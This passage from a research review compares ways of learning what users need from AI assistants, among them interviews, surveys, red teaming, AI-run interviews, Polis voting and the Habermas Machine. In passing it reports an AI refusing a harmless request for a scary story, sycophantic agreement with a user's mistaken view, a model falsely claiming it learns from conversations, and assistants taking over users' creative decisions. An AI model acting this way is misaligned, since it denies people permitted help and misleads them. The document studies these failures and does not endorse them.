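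One of their examples shows why it matters to know the reasons for a preference. A user types "I have a flurk in my glooben!", and in both answers the assistant politely asks what this means. The person judging the answers preferred the longer one, so a model given only that choice might learn that people like detail. But the judge's written explanation was about the tone of the shorter answer, which seemed dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the question "in English".

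The researchers had a language model rewrite thousands of these statements as general principles. A program then grouped similar principles, and the model summarised each group. The researchers kept the reason-based principles that best predicted people's choices and the PRISM-based principles whose groups had the most similar members.

The researchers recruited 101 people to judge the results. Of the 51 who compared the whole lists, 41 preferred the one built from reasons and values for their own use, and 10 preferred the one built from choices alone. They split almost the same way on which list should govern AI for the US population. The other 50 people each rated six single principles without seeing the lists, but in their ratings, principles from the choices-only list averaged slightly higher on all nine questions.

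Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. A simpler explanation is that people who see one principle at a time can't notice what is missing. The choices-only list is ten variations on answering clearly, politely and in detail. Hardly anyone would object to "Directly answers the user's specific request", but the list doesn't mention false information, harm or bias. People who saw it beside the list built from reasons and values could notice these gaps. All 70 of their explanations that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the reasons-and-values list.

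The study can't show how much the written reasons contributed, because the list that used them also drew on PRISM. Words related to fairness appear in 11.5 per cent of PRISM's statements but 0.7 per cent of the written reasons, so the principles people valued most may have come from PRISM. A third list, built from choices and reasons without PRISM, would have separated the two effects.

The researchers also trained a small model on each list and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. By their own classification, the model trained on the choices-only list made harmful or violent suggestions in 37 per cent of its answers, and the other model in 11 per cent. The two models scored about the same on a test of general knowledge.

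Bell and colleagues point out that people comparing answers rarely comment on something the model already does well. For example, if neither answer is abusive, nobody will say they chose one because it wasn't abusive. ExpectBench also misses needs that the model already meets, because it includes only needs that the first answer failed to meet.

### What each method contributes

The table compares interviews, surveys and red teaming as teams usually practise them.

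| | Interviews | Surveys | Rules from red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs they typically find | Needs behind precautions and workarounds, with the circumstances | Wishes that come to mind quickly, and how common a suspected need is | Must-be needs that a failure exposes, including rare harms and harms to people other than the user |
| What they typically miss | Rare needs, and needs of people the team didn't reach | Needs that no question names, and what people would give up to have one met | Attractive needs, and how much a needless refusal bothers people |
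| Whose view counts | A few users, and the analysts who sort their accounts | Many respondents, within the questions that researchers chose | The testers, and whoever decides what the assistant should have done |
| Form of the output | Named needs with examples | Percentages, ratings and rankings | Mostly prohibitions, with cases to test them on |

Some findings recur across methods, such as users' need to know when the model is uncertain. A participant in DeepMind's focus groups wanted the chatbot to admit that it couldn't judge a case. PRISM's participants often asked for a model that says when it doesn't know. A tester who discovers that the model has made up an article will write a similar rule. Since these people had different tasks and used different models, this need is unlikely to come from one questionnaire or one analyst. Agreement on "accuracy" alone would be weaker evidence of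 a shared need, because nobody is against accuracy and people mean different things by it.

The methods disagree more about refusals. A tester looking for harmful answers counts a refusal as a success, but users who wanted the answer call it censorship. The testers' and users' complaints are both valid, but each covers only one side of the rule. Interviews can help by showing what the user was trying to do, as with the survey respondent who wanted to rehearse coming out to a parent.

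### Separating the method from the people and the question

Much of the disagreement between studies may have little to do with method, since two surveys can differ as much as a survey and a set of interviews. *Beyond Benchmarks* asked people which features they wanted, and 9 per cent of the answers named factual accuracy. PRISM asked participants to imagine instructing a model, and 49 per cent of them mentioned truthfulness. People who already expect an assistant to be accurate may not think of accuracy as a feature.

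The same people can give different answers when the question changes. In PRISM, participants' open answers on truthfulness differed from their ratings of it. The answers of the German interviewees who mentioned privacy only after seeing the list also changed, even though the method, the people and the software stayed the same.

Other differences may come from the people, but those differences are hard to isolate. For example, the American students and Indian professionals who meant different things by "bias" had also mostly asked the history tutor about different subjects.

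The comparison between DeepMind's focus groups and developers' published rules is harder still to interpret. Different people wrote each set of rules, after seeing different material and with different responsibilities. Any of these differences could explain the focus groups' greater emphasis on impartiality, so the comparison doesn't show that discussion itself makes people care about it.

The setting can also matter. Klünder's focus groups met in person, while the interviews took place online. *Comparing Interview and Focus Group Data Collected in Person and Online* reports that earlier studies had mixed results on whether this changes what people say, but that the limited evidence suggests people use fewer words online and raise themes more efficiently.

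### A study that could settle it

None of these comparisons used interviews, a survey and red teaming with users of the same assistant. To do so, researchers could recruit several hundred people who use an assistant to edit documents, including some who have given up on it. They would randomly assign each person to an interview, a survey or a red-teaming session, in which participants try to make the assistant fail. All three methods would cover the same kind of editing, so the topic could not explain any difference in the results.

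The researchers should split each method's participants into two halves and analyse them separately. Suppose the two halves of the interviews share 50 per cent of their needs. The choice of method then hardly matters if the interviews and the survey share 45 per cent, but it matters a great deal if they share only 10 per cent. The halves would have to be the same size as the samples compared across methods, since larger samples overlap more. The people who match the needs should not know which method each need came from.

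To test the methods against known faults, the researchers could alter an assistant to make certain mistakes and have everyone spend an hour editing supplied documents with it before the random assignment. For one user in ten, for example, it might change "we hope to" to "we will". With 30 interviewees, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one has had this happen. If several such groups all fail to bring it up, the likely reason is that people didn't notice it or didn't mention it, rather than that the sample was too small. The researchers would have to tell participants about the mistakes afterwards. People may also check a supplied document less carefully than their own contract, so this test would show which method finds a known fault, but not how much users mind it.

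To find out whether people care about the needs that each method found, the researchers could show new users pairs of answers that differ only in whether they meet one of those needs, and point out the difference. The pairs could cover needs that only one method found. If people care about the needs that only red teaming found but not those that only the survey found, a longer list from the survey is no advantage. The researchers should also record how many hours each method took, including the analysis, because a team choosing between 20 interviews and 500 questionnaires will need time both to collect the answers and to analyse them.

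## Interviewing and sorting by AI at large scale

Thirty interviews will probably miss a need that one user in a hundred has, and few teams can pay people to hold thousands of interviews and read them all. A language model can do much of this work by conducting the interviews and sorting the answers. Teams can then interview as many people as they would survey, although the interviews are shorter and nobody watches the participants work.

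### How an AI interviewer works

Anthropic Interviewer is a version of Anthropic's Claude model that interviews people by text chat. Anthropic says it works in three stages. First, researchers set the study's goals and questions, Claude drafts an interview guide, and the researchers revise it. Claude then interviews each participant in their own language, asking everyone the same main questions and adapting its follow-ups to the answers. Finally, Claude sorts the transcripts into themes and picks out quotations, and researchers check and interpret the results.

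An AI interviewer can do much of what a human interviewer does. It can ask about the last document someone edited and then, as in laddering, ask why a change mattered. But it can't hear a lawyer hesitate or see her open an old contract in a second window, so it misses the window unless she mentions it. It also starts each interview afresh unless somebody revises the guide, whereas a person who has heard three users describe the same precaution will ask the fourth about it.

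One participant posted an interview online as *[INT.001] Anthropic Research Study*. The interviewer opened with a good question, asking what the participant had last used a chatbot for. The participant had been trying to find out why a privacy program had broken the wifi on their computer. The interviewer remarked that this sounded like a specific technical issue, then asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Moving on made sense in a study of people's hopes, but an interviewer who wanted to know how an assistant should behave would have stayed with the wifi problem and asked what the assistant tried first and whether it changed any settings without permission.

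The introduction also asked participants not to share anything private, such as health details. This protects them, but it also discourages them from mentioning needs they might find easier to admit to a program than to a person.

### The pilot with 1,250 professionals

Anthropic (2025) first tried the tool on 1,250 people from crowdwork platforms, all of whom had a main job other than crowdwork. A thousand came from a general mix of occupations, 125 were creative professionals and 125 were scientists. Each interview took 10 to 15 minutes.

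Some of the answers were about how an assistant behaves. Trust and reliability were the main barrier to using AI in 79 per cent of the interviews with scientists. One scientist in information security said that having to check every detail defeats the purpose of handing over the work. A chemical engineer complained that answers changed with the phrasing of the question. A trainer can test for this by asking the same question in several ways. All 125 creative professionals wanted to stay in control of their work, yet many described moments when the AI had made the creative decisions.

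What people said about their use of AI also differed from usage records. In the interviews, 65 per cent described AI's main role as working with them on a task and 35 per cent as doing the task for them. In an earlier analysis of conversations with Claude, it worked with the user on 47 per cent of tasks and did 49 per cent for them. Anthropic suggests several explanations, including that the two samples differed, that users may rework a text after the chat ends, and that people may see their use as more collaborative than it is. The interview figures also count people while the conversation figures count tasks, and someone who mostly works with an assistant may still hand it dozens of small jobs.

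About 98 per cent of participants rated their satisfaction with the interviews at 5 or more out of 7, and 97 per cent gave similar ratings for how well the conversation had captured their thoughts. But people can enjoy an interview without revealing anything that a plain questionnaire would have missed.

### Whether adaptive follow-ups help

An earlier experiment, reported in *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models* (Cuevas, Scurrell and colleagues, 2023), tested this directly by having chatbots interview 399 employees of a large American technology company about the values AI systems should follow. Each person discussed three values, such as safety or fairness, and answered two follow-up questions on each. One group always got the same follow-ups, which asked them to elaborate and to give an example. A second group got follow-ups that GPT-3.5 wrote in response to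 their answers. The third group got these too, plus a warm-up question and a closing summary they could confirm or correct.

The adaptive questions made the interviews more pleasant. Average satisfaction on an 11-point scale was 5.2 with fixed follow-ups and 6.7 and 7.1 in the other two groups. However, participants in all three groups wrote about as much, averaging between 242 and 258 words. Two researchers coded 39 conversations, dividing each into three segments. Most segments were clear and relevant, but only 32 per cent showed why the participant held a belief, and 22 per cent contained concrete personal evidence. The adaptive questions made the conversation flow better but did not significantly improve either of these.

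The wording of the questions may be part of the problem. The chatbot asked one person for specific ways in which AI systems could "better promote human autonomy", which invites policy advice. Asking "When did an assistant last decide something that you wanted to decide yourself?" would have been more likely to get the person to describe a specific experience.

The chatbot could also lead people toward particular answers. In one conversation, it said, "I completely agree that AI should not show any bias", before asking its next question. Cuevas and colleagues found that such opinions often appeared when the chatbot was acknowledging what someone had said. The closing summary was meant to catch misunderstandings, but one participant reported that it left out one of their most important points even after they corrected it twice.

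These results are weaker evidence against AI interviewers than they first appear. The researchers coded only 13 conversations per group, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit. They also looked for answers that help a sociologist understand a person's life, and someone training an AI assistant may need something else. For example, one participant said an assistant must not tell a suicidal teenager that there is nothing to live for. A trainer could immediately write a rule from that, but the coders scored the conversation low on personal evidence, even though their guide allowed hypothetical examples.

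GPT-3.5 is also much less capable than the models of 2026, and Cuevas and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might have done better. They recommend using chatbots as adaptive surveys for jobs such as collecting customer feedback, but keeping human researchers involved when the aim is to understand people's motives.

### What 80,508 Claude users hoped for

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview. Within a week, 80,508 people from 159 countries had taken part, in 70 languages. At 10 to 15 minutes each, the interviews took between 13,000 and 20,000 hours in total, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one human interviewer. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports the results. Claude read each person's answer to the magic wand question and sorted their main hope into a single category.

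| Main hope | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% | Handing over routine tasks to concentrate on harder or more meaningful work |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% | Personal growth, emotional wellbeing, better health |
| Life management | 13.5% | Help with schedules and planning, less mental load |
| Time freedom | 11.1% | More time for family, friends, hobbies and rest |
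| Financial independence | 9.7% | Extra income or economic security |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% | Solving problems such as disease and poverty |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% | Starting and growing a business |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% | Gaining knowledge and skills |
| Creative expression | 5.6% | Making games, films, books or music |

Many people began by talking about productivity, then turned to life outside work when the interviewer asked what being more productive would make possible. Someone who asked for automated emails, for example, might really want more time with their family. An office worker in Colombia said AI had made them efficient enough to cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. Others wanted relief from the mental load of running a household or a career.

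This is the study's closest result to an unstated need, and a form that only asked "what do you want from AI?" could easily have missed it. But the shares in the table depend on when the interviewer stops. One more question moves a person who wants help with email from the professional excellence category to time freedom. Each further "what would that enable?" shifts answers towards family, health and money, because most work eventually serves one of these. The question also assumes that people want productivity for the sake of something else, so someone who simply likes doing a job well has to think of a further reason.

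A trainer can do little with the final answer. "More time with my daughter", like the fundraiser's "because our reputation matters", is sincere but fits almost anyone. It doesn't settle whether an assistant should send routine emails by itself or draft them and wait for approval. A parent who spends the evening apologising for a badly worded email gets no extra time with her daughter. To learn which she needs, the interviewer would have to return to a particular case and ask what she changed in the last email the assistant drafted, and how long that took.

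Putting each person in one category loses information too. A manager in Denmark said that having AI handle the mental load would give back "undivided attention". Claude filed this under life management, but it would fit time freedom nearly as well. Anthropic combines life management, time freedom and financial independence into a broader group, people who want to make room for life, who make up about a third of the sample. That total isn't affected by how Claude divided people among the three categories, but it does depend on whether Claude put people who want to finish work sooner under time freedom or professional excellence.

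### What the interviews show about behaviour

The answers about worries are more useful to someone deciding how an assistant should act. The interviewer asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against people's vision or values, and this time Claude could put an answer in more than one category. Jobs and the economy came up in 22.3 per cent of interviews, and loss of human autonomy in 21.9 per cent. Three of the 13 main categories directly concern how assistants behave: unreliability (26.7 per cent), too many restrictions (11.7 per cent), and sycophancy (10.8 per cent).

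An employee in Brazil had to take photos to convince an AI that it was wrong. This suggests that an assistant should correct itself when a user gives it good evidence. But an American said that Claude had reinforced their inaccurate view of their family's problems and should have been more critical. So an assistant also should not change its answer merely because the user insists.

Complaints about restrictions and about sycophancy were almost equally common. An assistant can refuse fewer reasonable requests and also flatter people less, so the two complaints don't cancel out, even if one seems to call for leniency and the other for strictness.

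In a separate analysis, Claude searched each full interview for people who found that unreliability got in the way of good decisions. It identified 37 per cent of interviewees, most of whom had experienced this themselves. The difference between the two definitions may explain some of the rise from 26.7 per cent. But people may also have mentioned errors when describing what AI had done for them, then thought of larger matters when asked how it might develop, which would fit a must-be need.

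Nearly half of the lawyers had run into unreliability themselves. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) quotes one who gave the AI very specific rules for reading a legal document, but "it diverges every time". A developer would want to know which rules it broke and what the lawyer then had to check. A team could ask a model to search all the transcripts for every case in which a user had to correct or verify something. The results would be closer to a list of needs than the nine hopes are.

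The share of people who mention a concern also depends greatly on the question. Surveillance and privacy came up in 13.1 per cent of these interviews. Only a tiny share of PRISM's open answers mentioned them, while a majority of Americans wanted action on privacy when a survey mentioned it by name. An AI interviewer that asks only about hopes and fears for the future will miss needs that a question about yesterday's work would bring up, however many people it interviews.

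### Letting a model sort the answers

A model can sort interviews into categories that researchers have already chosen, or form groups from the material. Kawakita would have objected to the first approach. Anthropic's pilot included the second, in which a separate tool found themes in the transcripts and counted how many people raised each.

Automatic affinity grouping commonly starts with a model writing a short summary of each observation. Another program converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists, and groups the summaries whose lists are closest. Finally, a model reads each group and names it.

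Given the 15 notes about editing, such a program might group the lawyer's complaint about a friendlier tone with the nurse's note that the tone of a dosage line had softened. The human sorters separated these because a patient could misread the dose. A model could make the same distinction if it first wrote down what each user stood to lose, but the team would then be sorting the model's interpretations. Someone can catch a bad interpretation by rereading all 15 notes, but nobody will reread 80,000 interviews to do so.

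In the 2023 experiment, Cuevas and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 code the same segments as the researchers, with varying numbers of worked examples. Even with the best model and prompt for each measure, agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.10 to 0.53. It was lowest on whether a participant had explained why they held a belief, which is close to what a sorter must recognise to get from a request to a need. The researchers dropped the idea of having a model code the rest. Newer models may well do better, but there was another problem when a model coded PRISM's answers. Its own list of codes became broader and more repetitive as it read on.

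Accuracy on one sorting task is a poor guide to accuracy on another. For a different study, Anthropic tested a sentiment classifier on public datasets. The classifier correctly labelled 92.4 per cent of film reviews, which are either positive or negative, and 67.6 per cent of tweets, which could also be neutral. The best published result on the tweets was not much higher, at 73.4 per cent. The categories "life management" and "time freedom" are at least as hard to tell apart as a neutral tweet and a mildly positive one.

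In the economics analysis, Claude had to infer many of the participants' traits because nobody had asked about them directly. It worked out occupations from passing remarks, and could infer career stage for only about half of the participants. It also rated each person's change in productivity from 1 to 7, where 1 meant less productive, 2 meant no change, and 3 to 7 meant gains. The average was 5.1, although 42 per cent of people had given no clear indication either way. Anthropic acknowledges that the inferences could be wrong and recommends confirming the findings with structured surveys.

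Sorting errors matter most for rare needs, which are the best reason to hold so many interviews. Suppose a share $p$ of participants mention a need, the model correctly flags a share $s$ of them, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of everyone else. The share it reports is

$$sp + f(1-p).$$

If 1 per cent of interviews mention the need, and the model correctly flags 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest, it will flag 2.9 per cent in total. Out of 80,508 interviews, that is about 2,300, and more than two thirds of them would be mistakes. The usual margin of error for a sample this large, about a tenth of a percentage point, does not account for these mistakes.

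The same model would still be very useful for finding examples. About 31 of every 100 interviews it flagged would contain the need, while someone reading interviews at random would have to read about 3,100 to find that many. A team can therefore have people read the interviews the model flags. To estimate how common the need is, it would also need to have them read a random sample of the interviews the model did not flag.

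### One company's model in every role

Claude interviewed Claude users in December and then classified their answers for Anthropic, the company that sells it. Anthropic says the interviewees were active users who had already found enough value to continue, so people who had tried Claude and left were unlikely to take part. A separate Anthropic survey suggests how much this could affect the results: 54 per cent of Americans who use AI at work every day were worried about job losses, compared with 70 per cent of those who don't use AI at all.

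It also acknowledges that asking about hopes first may have made people dwell on the positive, and that they may have put less effort into later answers. *What do you want from AI?*, an article in the newsletter Hybrid Horizons, reports that 97.6 per cent gave a substantive answer about their hopes and 88.1 per cent about their concerns.

The order of the questions could affect another finding. Anthropic reports that people who mention a benefit of AI are more likely to mention a matching harm. For example, those who value its emotional support are three times as likely to fear becoming dependent on it. Asking people for a hope and then for anything that might work against it could produce such pairs. Anthropic replies that question order would have affected all five pairs it studied about equally, but the increase in likelihood ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times. This is a fair argument that question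 order can't explain the whole effect, but it could still have raised all five figures.

Leading questions are a greater risk when one model conducts every interview, because a bias in its instructions can affect all of them. Anthropic put its hypotheses about each group into the instructions for the pilot interviewer. Human interviewers usually know their team's hypotheses too, but ten people will be biased in somewhat different ways. The AI interviewer also began by introducing itself as an AI from Anthropic, as the transcript posted as *anthropic research subject #80,508* shows. This may have made some participants more polite and others blunter than they would be with a person.

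Using the same model to interview and to classify can also hide the model's mistakes. If Claude tends to overlook complaints that it lectures people, it may not ask about them in the interview or count them afterwards. Anthropic's researchers check the results, and they reviewed the published quotations by hand. The company also released the pilot transcripts, which is more useful to outsiders because they can sort the transcripts themselves, with a different model or by hand.

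The terms for later interviews allow Anthropic to combine people's answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude, and to compare the same person's answers across studies. This could show whether groups who say they want to stay in control still hand over whole tasks.

It is also uncertain how much the conversation itself added. A commenter on the Hybrid Horizons article who had run large surveys inside other products said that simple open questions had drawn equally personal answers there. This is one person's recollection, but it agrees with the 2023 experiment, in which fixed follow-ups did about as well as adaptive ones. Anthropic could test this by giving a random tenth of its next participants only fixed follow-ups, then having raters who don't know which version each participant got count the needs in both sets of transcripts.

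## Deliberation with large populations

In a focus group of six, each person can easily hear the other five. If a thousand people each spoke for two minutes, everyone would have to listen for 33 hours. An AI interviewer can question a thousand people at once, but none of them learns what the others said, so they can't object to another user's wish or realise from it that they need the same thing.

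*Deliberation* is structured discussion in which participants hear reasons and may revise their views. To get something similar from large numbers of people, designers have replaced listening with smaller tasks. In some designs, participants vote on short statements that others wrote, and a program groups people who voted alike. In others, a language model reads everyone's opinions and drafts a joint statement for them to criticise, or participants judge which of two values is wiser in a particular situation.

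*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is difficult to deliberate with large populations, using a trilemma from the political scientist James Fishkin. A decision process should include as many people as possible, give them equal influence, and have them think carefully, but it is hard to do all three. For example, an election gives everyone an equal vote but doesn't require them to think carefully about it. Structured discussions get people to do that, but can't include many of them.

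### How Polis finds agreement

Polis is an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's statements and add their own. Suppose eight people use it to decide how an assistant should edit documents. In this invented table, + means agree, − means disagree and 0 means pass.

| Statement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
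| Ask before changing anything but spelling | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | 0 |
| Fix clumsy sentences without asking | − | − | − | 0 | − | + | + | + | 0 |
| Leave quotations alone | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | 0 | 0.67 |
| Be helpful | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | 1 |
| Avoid tables, because my screen reader garbles them | 0 | 0 | + | 0 | 0 | 0 | − | 0 | 0 |

Polis first turns the votes into numbers (1, −1 and 0) and uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which people differ most. It then places everyone on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together. Here people differ most over asking first, so people 1 to 5 are at one end of the map and people 6 to 8 are at the other. "Be helpful" has no effect on the map because everyone voted the same way.

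K-means clustering then finds the groups. It starts with a few trial centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of the people assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until nobody changes group. In the example, it finds one group of five and one of three.

Finally, the *group-aware consensus* score multiplies together the level of agreement in each group:

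$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s).$$

Here $P$ is the estimated chance that a random member of group $g$ agrees with statement $s$. It has to be estimated because most people see only some of the statements, but in the table it is the share of the group who agreed. Everyone in the larger group and two of the three people in the smaller group want quotations left unchanged, so that statement scores $1 \times 0.67 = 0.67$.

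The rule about asking first would pass a simple majority vote, since five of the eight people want it, but it scores zero because nobody in the smaller group agrees. The quotation rule scores well, and a developer could train on it. But "Be helpful" scores highest even though it gives a developer no usable guidance, and the request about tables scores zero although only one person opposed it.

### Writing a constitution by vote

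Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project used Polis in 2023 to write a constitution for a language model. Huang, Liao and colleagues believe this produced the first language model trained on principles that members of the public had chosen together (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

The participants were 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. All of them had recently read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family. The researchers added this condition because pilots without it had produced too much unusable material, but it also excluded people who knew little about chatbots. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements.

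Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person. The paper gives 34, but that is the number of votes per statement. The researchers removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, and rewrote some others. That left 275 statements, and a typical participant saw about one in seven of them.

Polis found two opinion groups, but their members agreed on most things. Turning the votes into a constitution required several more choices.

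Huang and colleagues counted 95 separate ideas in the constitution that Anthropic was using for its Claude models, and kept the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85 per cent of each group agree with it. The researchers matched the number of ideas only to make the two constitutions comparable and to avoid problems in training.

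They also merged statements that repeated an idea, such as ten statements about bias and objectivity that became four, so that an idea wouldn't count for more just because several people had submitted it without seeing the others. That is reasonable, but merging discards information about which needs people think of independently. Anthropic's own constitution still contains repetitions, including six uses of the word "harmless".

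Finally, the training method needed instructions for choosing between two answers, so "AI should be respectful" was reworded as "Choose the response that is most respectful". All principles counted equally, and there was no guidance on what to do when they conflicted.

### What the public wrote

The public constitution has 75 principles and shares about half of its ideas with Anthropic's. It puts more weight on objectivity and impartiality, as the participants in DeepMind's focus groups did. Its principles also include making answers easy to understand and being flexible towards people with disabilities. More than half of its principles encourage a behavior, while most of Anthropic's discourage one.

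At least nine of the researchers' 21 statements reappear almost word for word in the final 75 principles. The 21 may therefore have had more influence than the researchers think, since they argue that so few could hardly have mattered among 275 statements. Five of the nine came from Anthropic's constitution, which explains some of the overlap between it and the final principles.

Voting did bring out at least one need that people rarely mention unprompted, since the final list includes a principle against invading privacy.

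The list also has gaps that reflect who voted. The voters were Americans, so people in other countries had no say in how the model should treat them. Anthropic's constitution has four principles about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or poorer countries. The public constitution has none, although the researchers had put a statement about respecting non-Western perspectives to the vote.

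### How the trained model behaved

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitution. In this kind of training, a language model compares pairs of answers, as a human rater does in RLHF, and picks the one that better fits a principle.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
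| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo scores are based on how often raters prefer one model to another, and a model with a 22-point lead is preferred about 53 per cent of the time. The difference in harmlessness was barely statistically significant, and the paper is inconsistent about it, since its table labels this score "harmfulness". The public's principles did not make the model noticeably less capable.

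The model trained on them also relied less on stereotypes. The researchers asked questions that give too little information to answer, to see whether a model falls back on prejudice. The public model showed less bias in all nine areas, with a particularly large improvement on disability. On another test, its opinions were slightly less like those of Americans across the political spectrum than the other model's were. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. Voters may well have wanted a chatbot that doesn't share their politics.

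Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests measures whether the model follows its constitution. Their example conversations are more informative. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it wasn't, while the other model said it had no view. But when a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, apparently because of the principle "Choose the response that is least scary". Few of the people who agreed with that statement probably wanted the model to refuse requests for scary stories.

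A principle about learning from mistakes also went wrong. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model answered that it became smarter as it received more data, while the other model correctly answered that it didn't learn from conversations. So a principle that sounded harmless to voters seems to have led the model to make a false claim. Voters couldn't have noticed either problem, because they never saw an answer that followed their rules.

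### Asking which value is wiser

Also in 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to guide AI. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviews the results and finds that almost all the projects were variations on Polis. It attributes this largely to OpenAI's call for proposals, which required at least 500 participants and described a hypothetical system based on Polis.

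Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) replaced short statements with interviews. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, they object that statements which do well on Polis are often vague, such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities". They also don't want to average people's values, because someone who has faced a situation may have learned something that most people haven't.

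*Moral graph elicitation* starts with a difficult request to an AI assistant. Participants chose a request from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, or someone asking about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then asked what the assistant should consider in its reply. If someone answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked questions similar to those used in laddering: what good thing the slogan protected, when they had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so.

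The chatbot then wrote a *values card*, which lists what the participant pays attention to when acting on that value. Participants could edit their cards. The cards can separate different meanings of the same word. For example, one card about honesty might cover matching a claim to the strength of its evidence, while another covers noticing how the other person could misunderstand.

Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories in which someone moves from one value to another. Participants read three of these and said whether the person had become wiser. If most people agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The arrows form the moral graph, and the researchers used PageRank, a method devised for ranking web pages, to find the highest-scoring values. If some people judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, both judgments raise D's score, even though nobody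 compared D with B.

Five hundred Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, spent a median of 15 minutes on the process. They produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, and the arrows contradicted each other in only one small loop. The chatbot got 97 per cent of participants to a values card, but that does not show that the cards were accurate. Participants' own judgements are better evidence of accuracy, and 89 per cent felt well represented, while the same share thought their value had ended up in a fair place in the graph. The researchers also ran two Polis discussions with similar samples, and participants rated the moral graph higher on every relevant question.

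The apparent agreement about wisdom deserves more doubt. Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write each story so that the change looked like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that some participants may simply have agreed with a persuasive story. They could measure this effect by showing half of the participants a story in which someone makes the opposite change. If most of that half also say the person became wiser, the original agreement is weak evidence of a gain in wisdom.

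Participants chose cards written for other situations as often as cards written for their own, at 38 per cent in both cases. The researchers take this to mean that the values carry over to new situations. But cards that suit abortion advice and homework equally well may also be rather general, which is the same criticism the researchers made of Polis.

They had not yet trained a model on the graph, so it was unclear whether users would like the result. They also noted that the best values for an assistant may differ from those for a person. Someone who would comfort a friend by sharing a memory may not want an assistant to invent one.

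### Goals from the public, rules from experts

A member of the public comparing two replies to someone in a mental health crisis may rightly want the person kept safe but misjudge which reply would do that. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) therefore asked the public only about goals and left the rules to experts.

About 300 Americans took part in a *collective dialogue* on Remesh, a platform where people contribute statements and react to each other's. GPT-4 turned the statements with the broadest support into draft goals. Seven mental health experts reworked these in two hours of workshops, and a second group of about 300 people voted on the result. A goal passed if it had the support of more than 75 per cent of all voters and more than 66 per cent of every segment of the population, such as each age group, religion or political party.

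The researchers did this for general questions about mental health, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations. Between 96 and 98 per cent of the public supported the final sets of goals, and support was at least 92 per cent in every segment. An earlier project in which the public voted on a whole policy had reached 76 per cent support. Konya and colleagues suspect that the improvement comes from separating goals from predictions, since people who disagree about what works can still want the same outcome. But goals may simply be harder to oppose, because almost everyone wants a suicidal person to survive.

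The experts then drew up 9 to 27 rules for each kind of request, partly from drafts by GPT-4. They judged whether each rule would help, hurt or make no difference to each goal. A rule's weight $w_r$ is the share of experts who said it would help minus the share who said it would hurt, averaged over the goals. Another model rates how well a reply follows each rule, from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it). If that rating is $a_r$, the reply's overall score is

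$$\frac{\sum_r w_r a_r}{\sum_r w_r}.$$

A reply that follows a rule with weight 0.6 and breaks one with weight 0.2 scores $(0.6-0.2)/0.8 = 0.5$.

Mental health experts also judged 65 replies directly against the goals, and their ratings correlated with these scores at 0.84, so the rules captured the experts' judgment well. However, people who had been in distress did not judge the replies, so the study can't show whether replies that experts consider respectful feel respectful to the people who receive them.

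### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is meant to produce a text that people have worked on together, which neither Polis nor a values card does. Members of a small group each write a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model writes a set of possible group statements, for instance 32. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new set. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

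The original study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), had 5,734 participants. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and found them clearer and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56 per cent preferred them, so the advantage was modest. Groups were less divided afterwards, and people approved of statements more once they had been revised after criticism. The same team got similar results with a representative British sample.

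Criticising a draft is a good way to bring out needs people haven't put into words, but the participants in these experiments discussed public policy, not how an assistant should edit a letter. The designers claim only that the system could "in principle" serve very large groups. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) adds that the system gives participants no information about the subject, so it works best with people who are already informed. For example, users who have never seen an assistant list its changes to a letter would have to think of that themselves.

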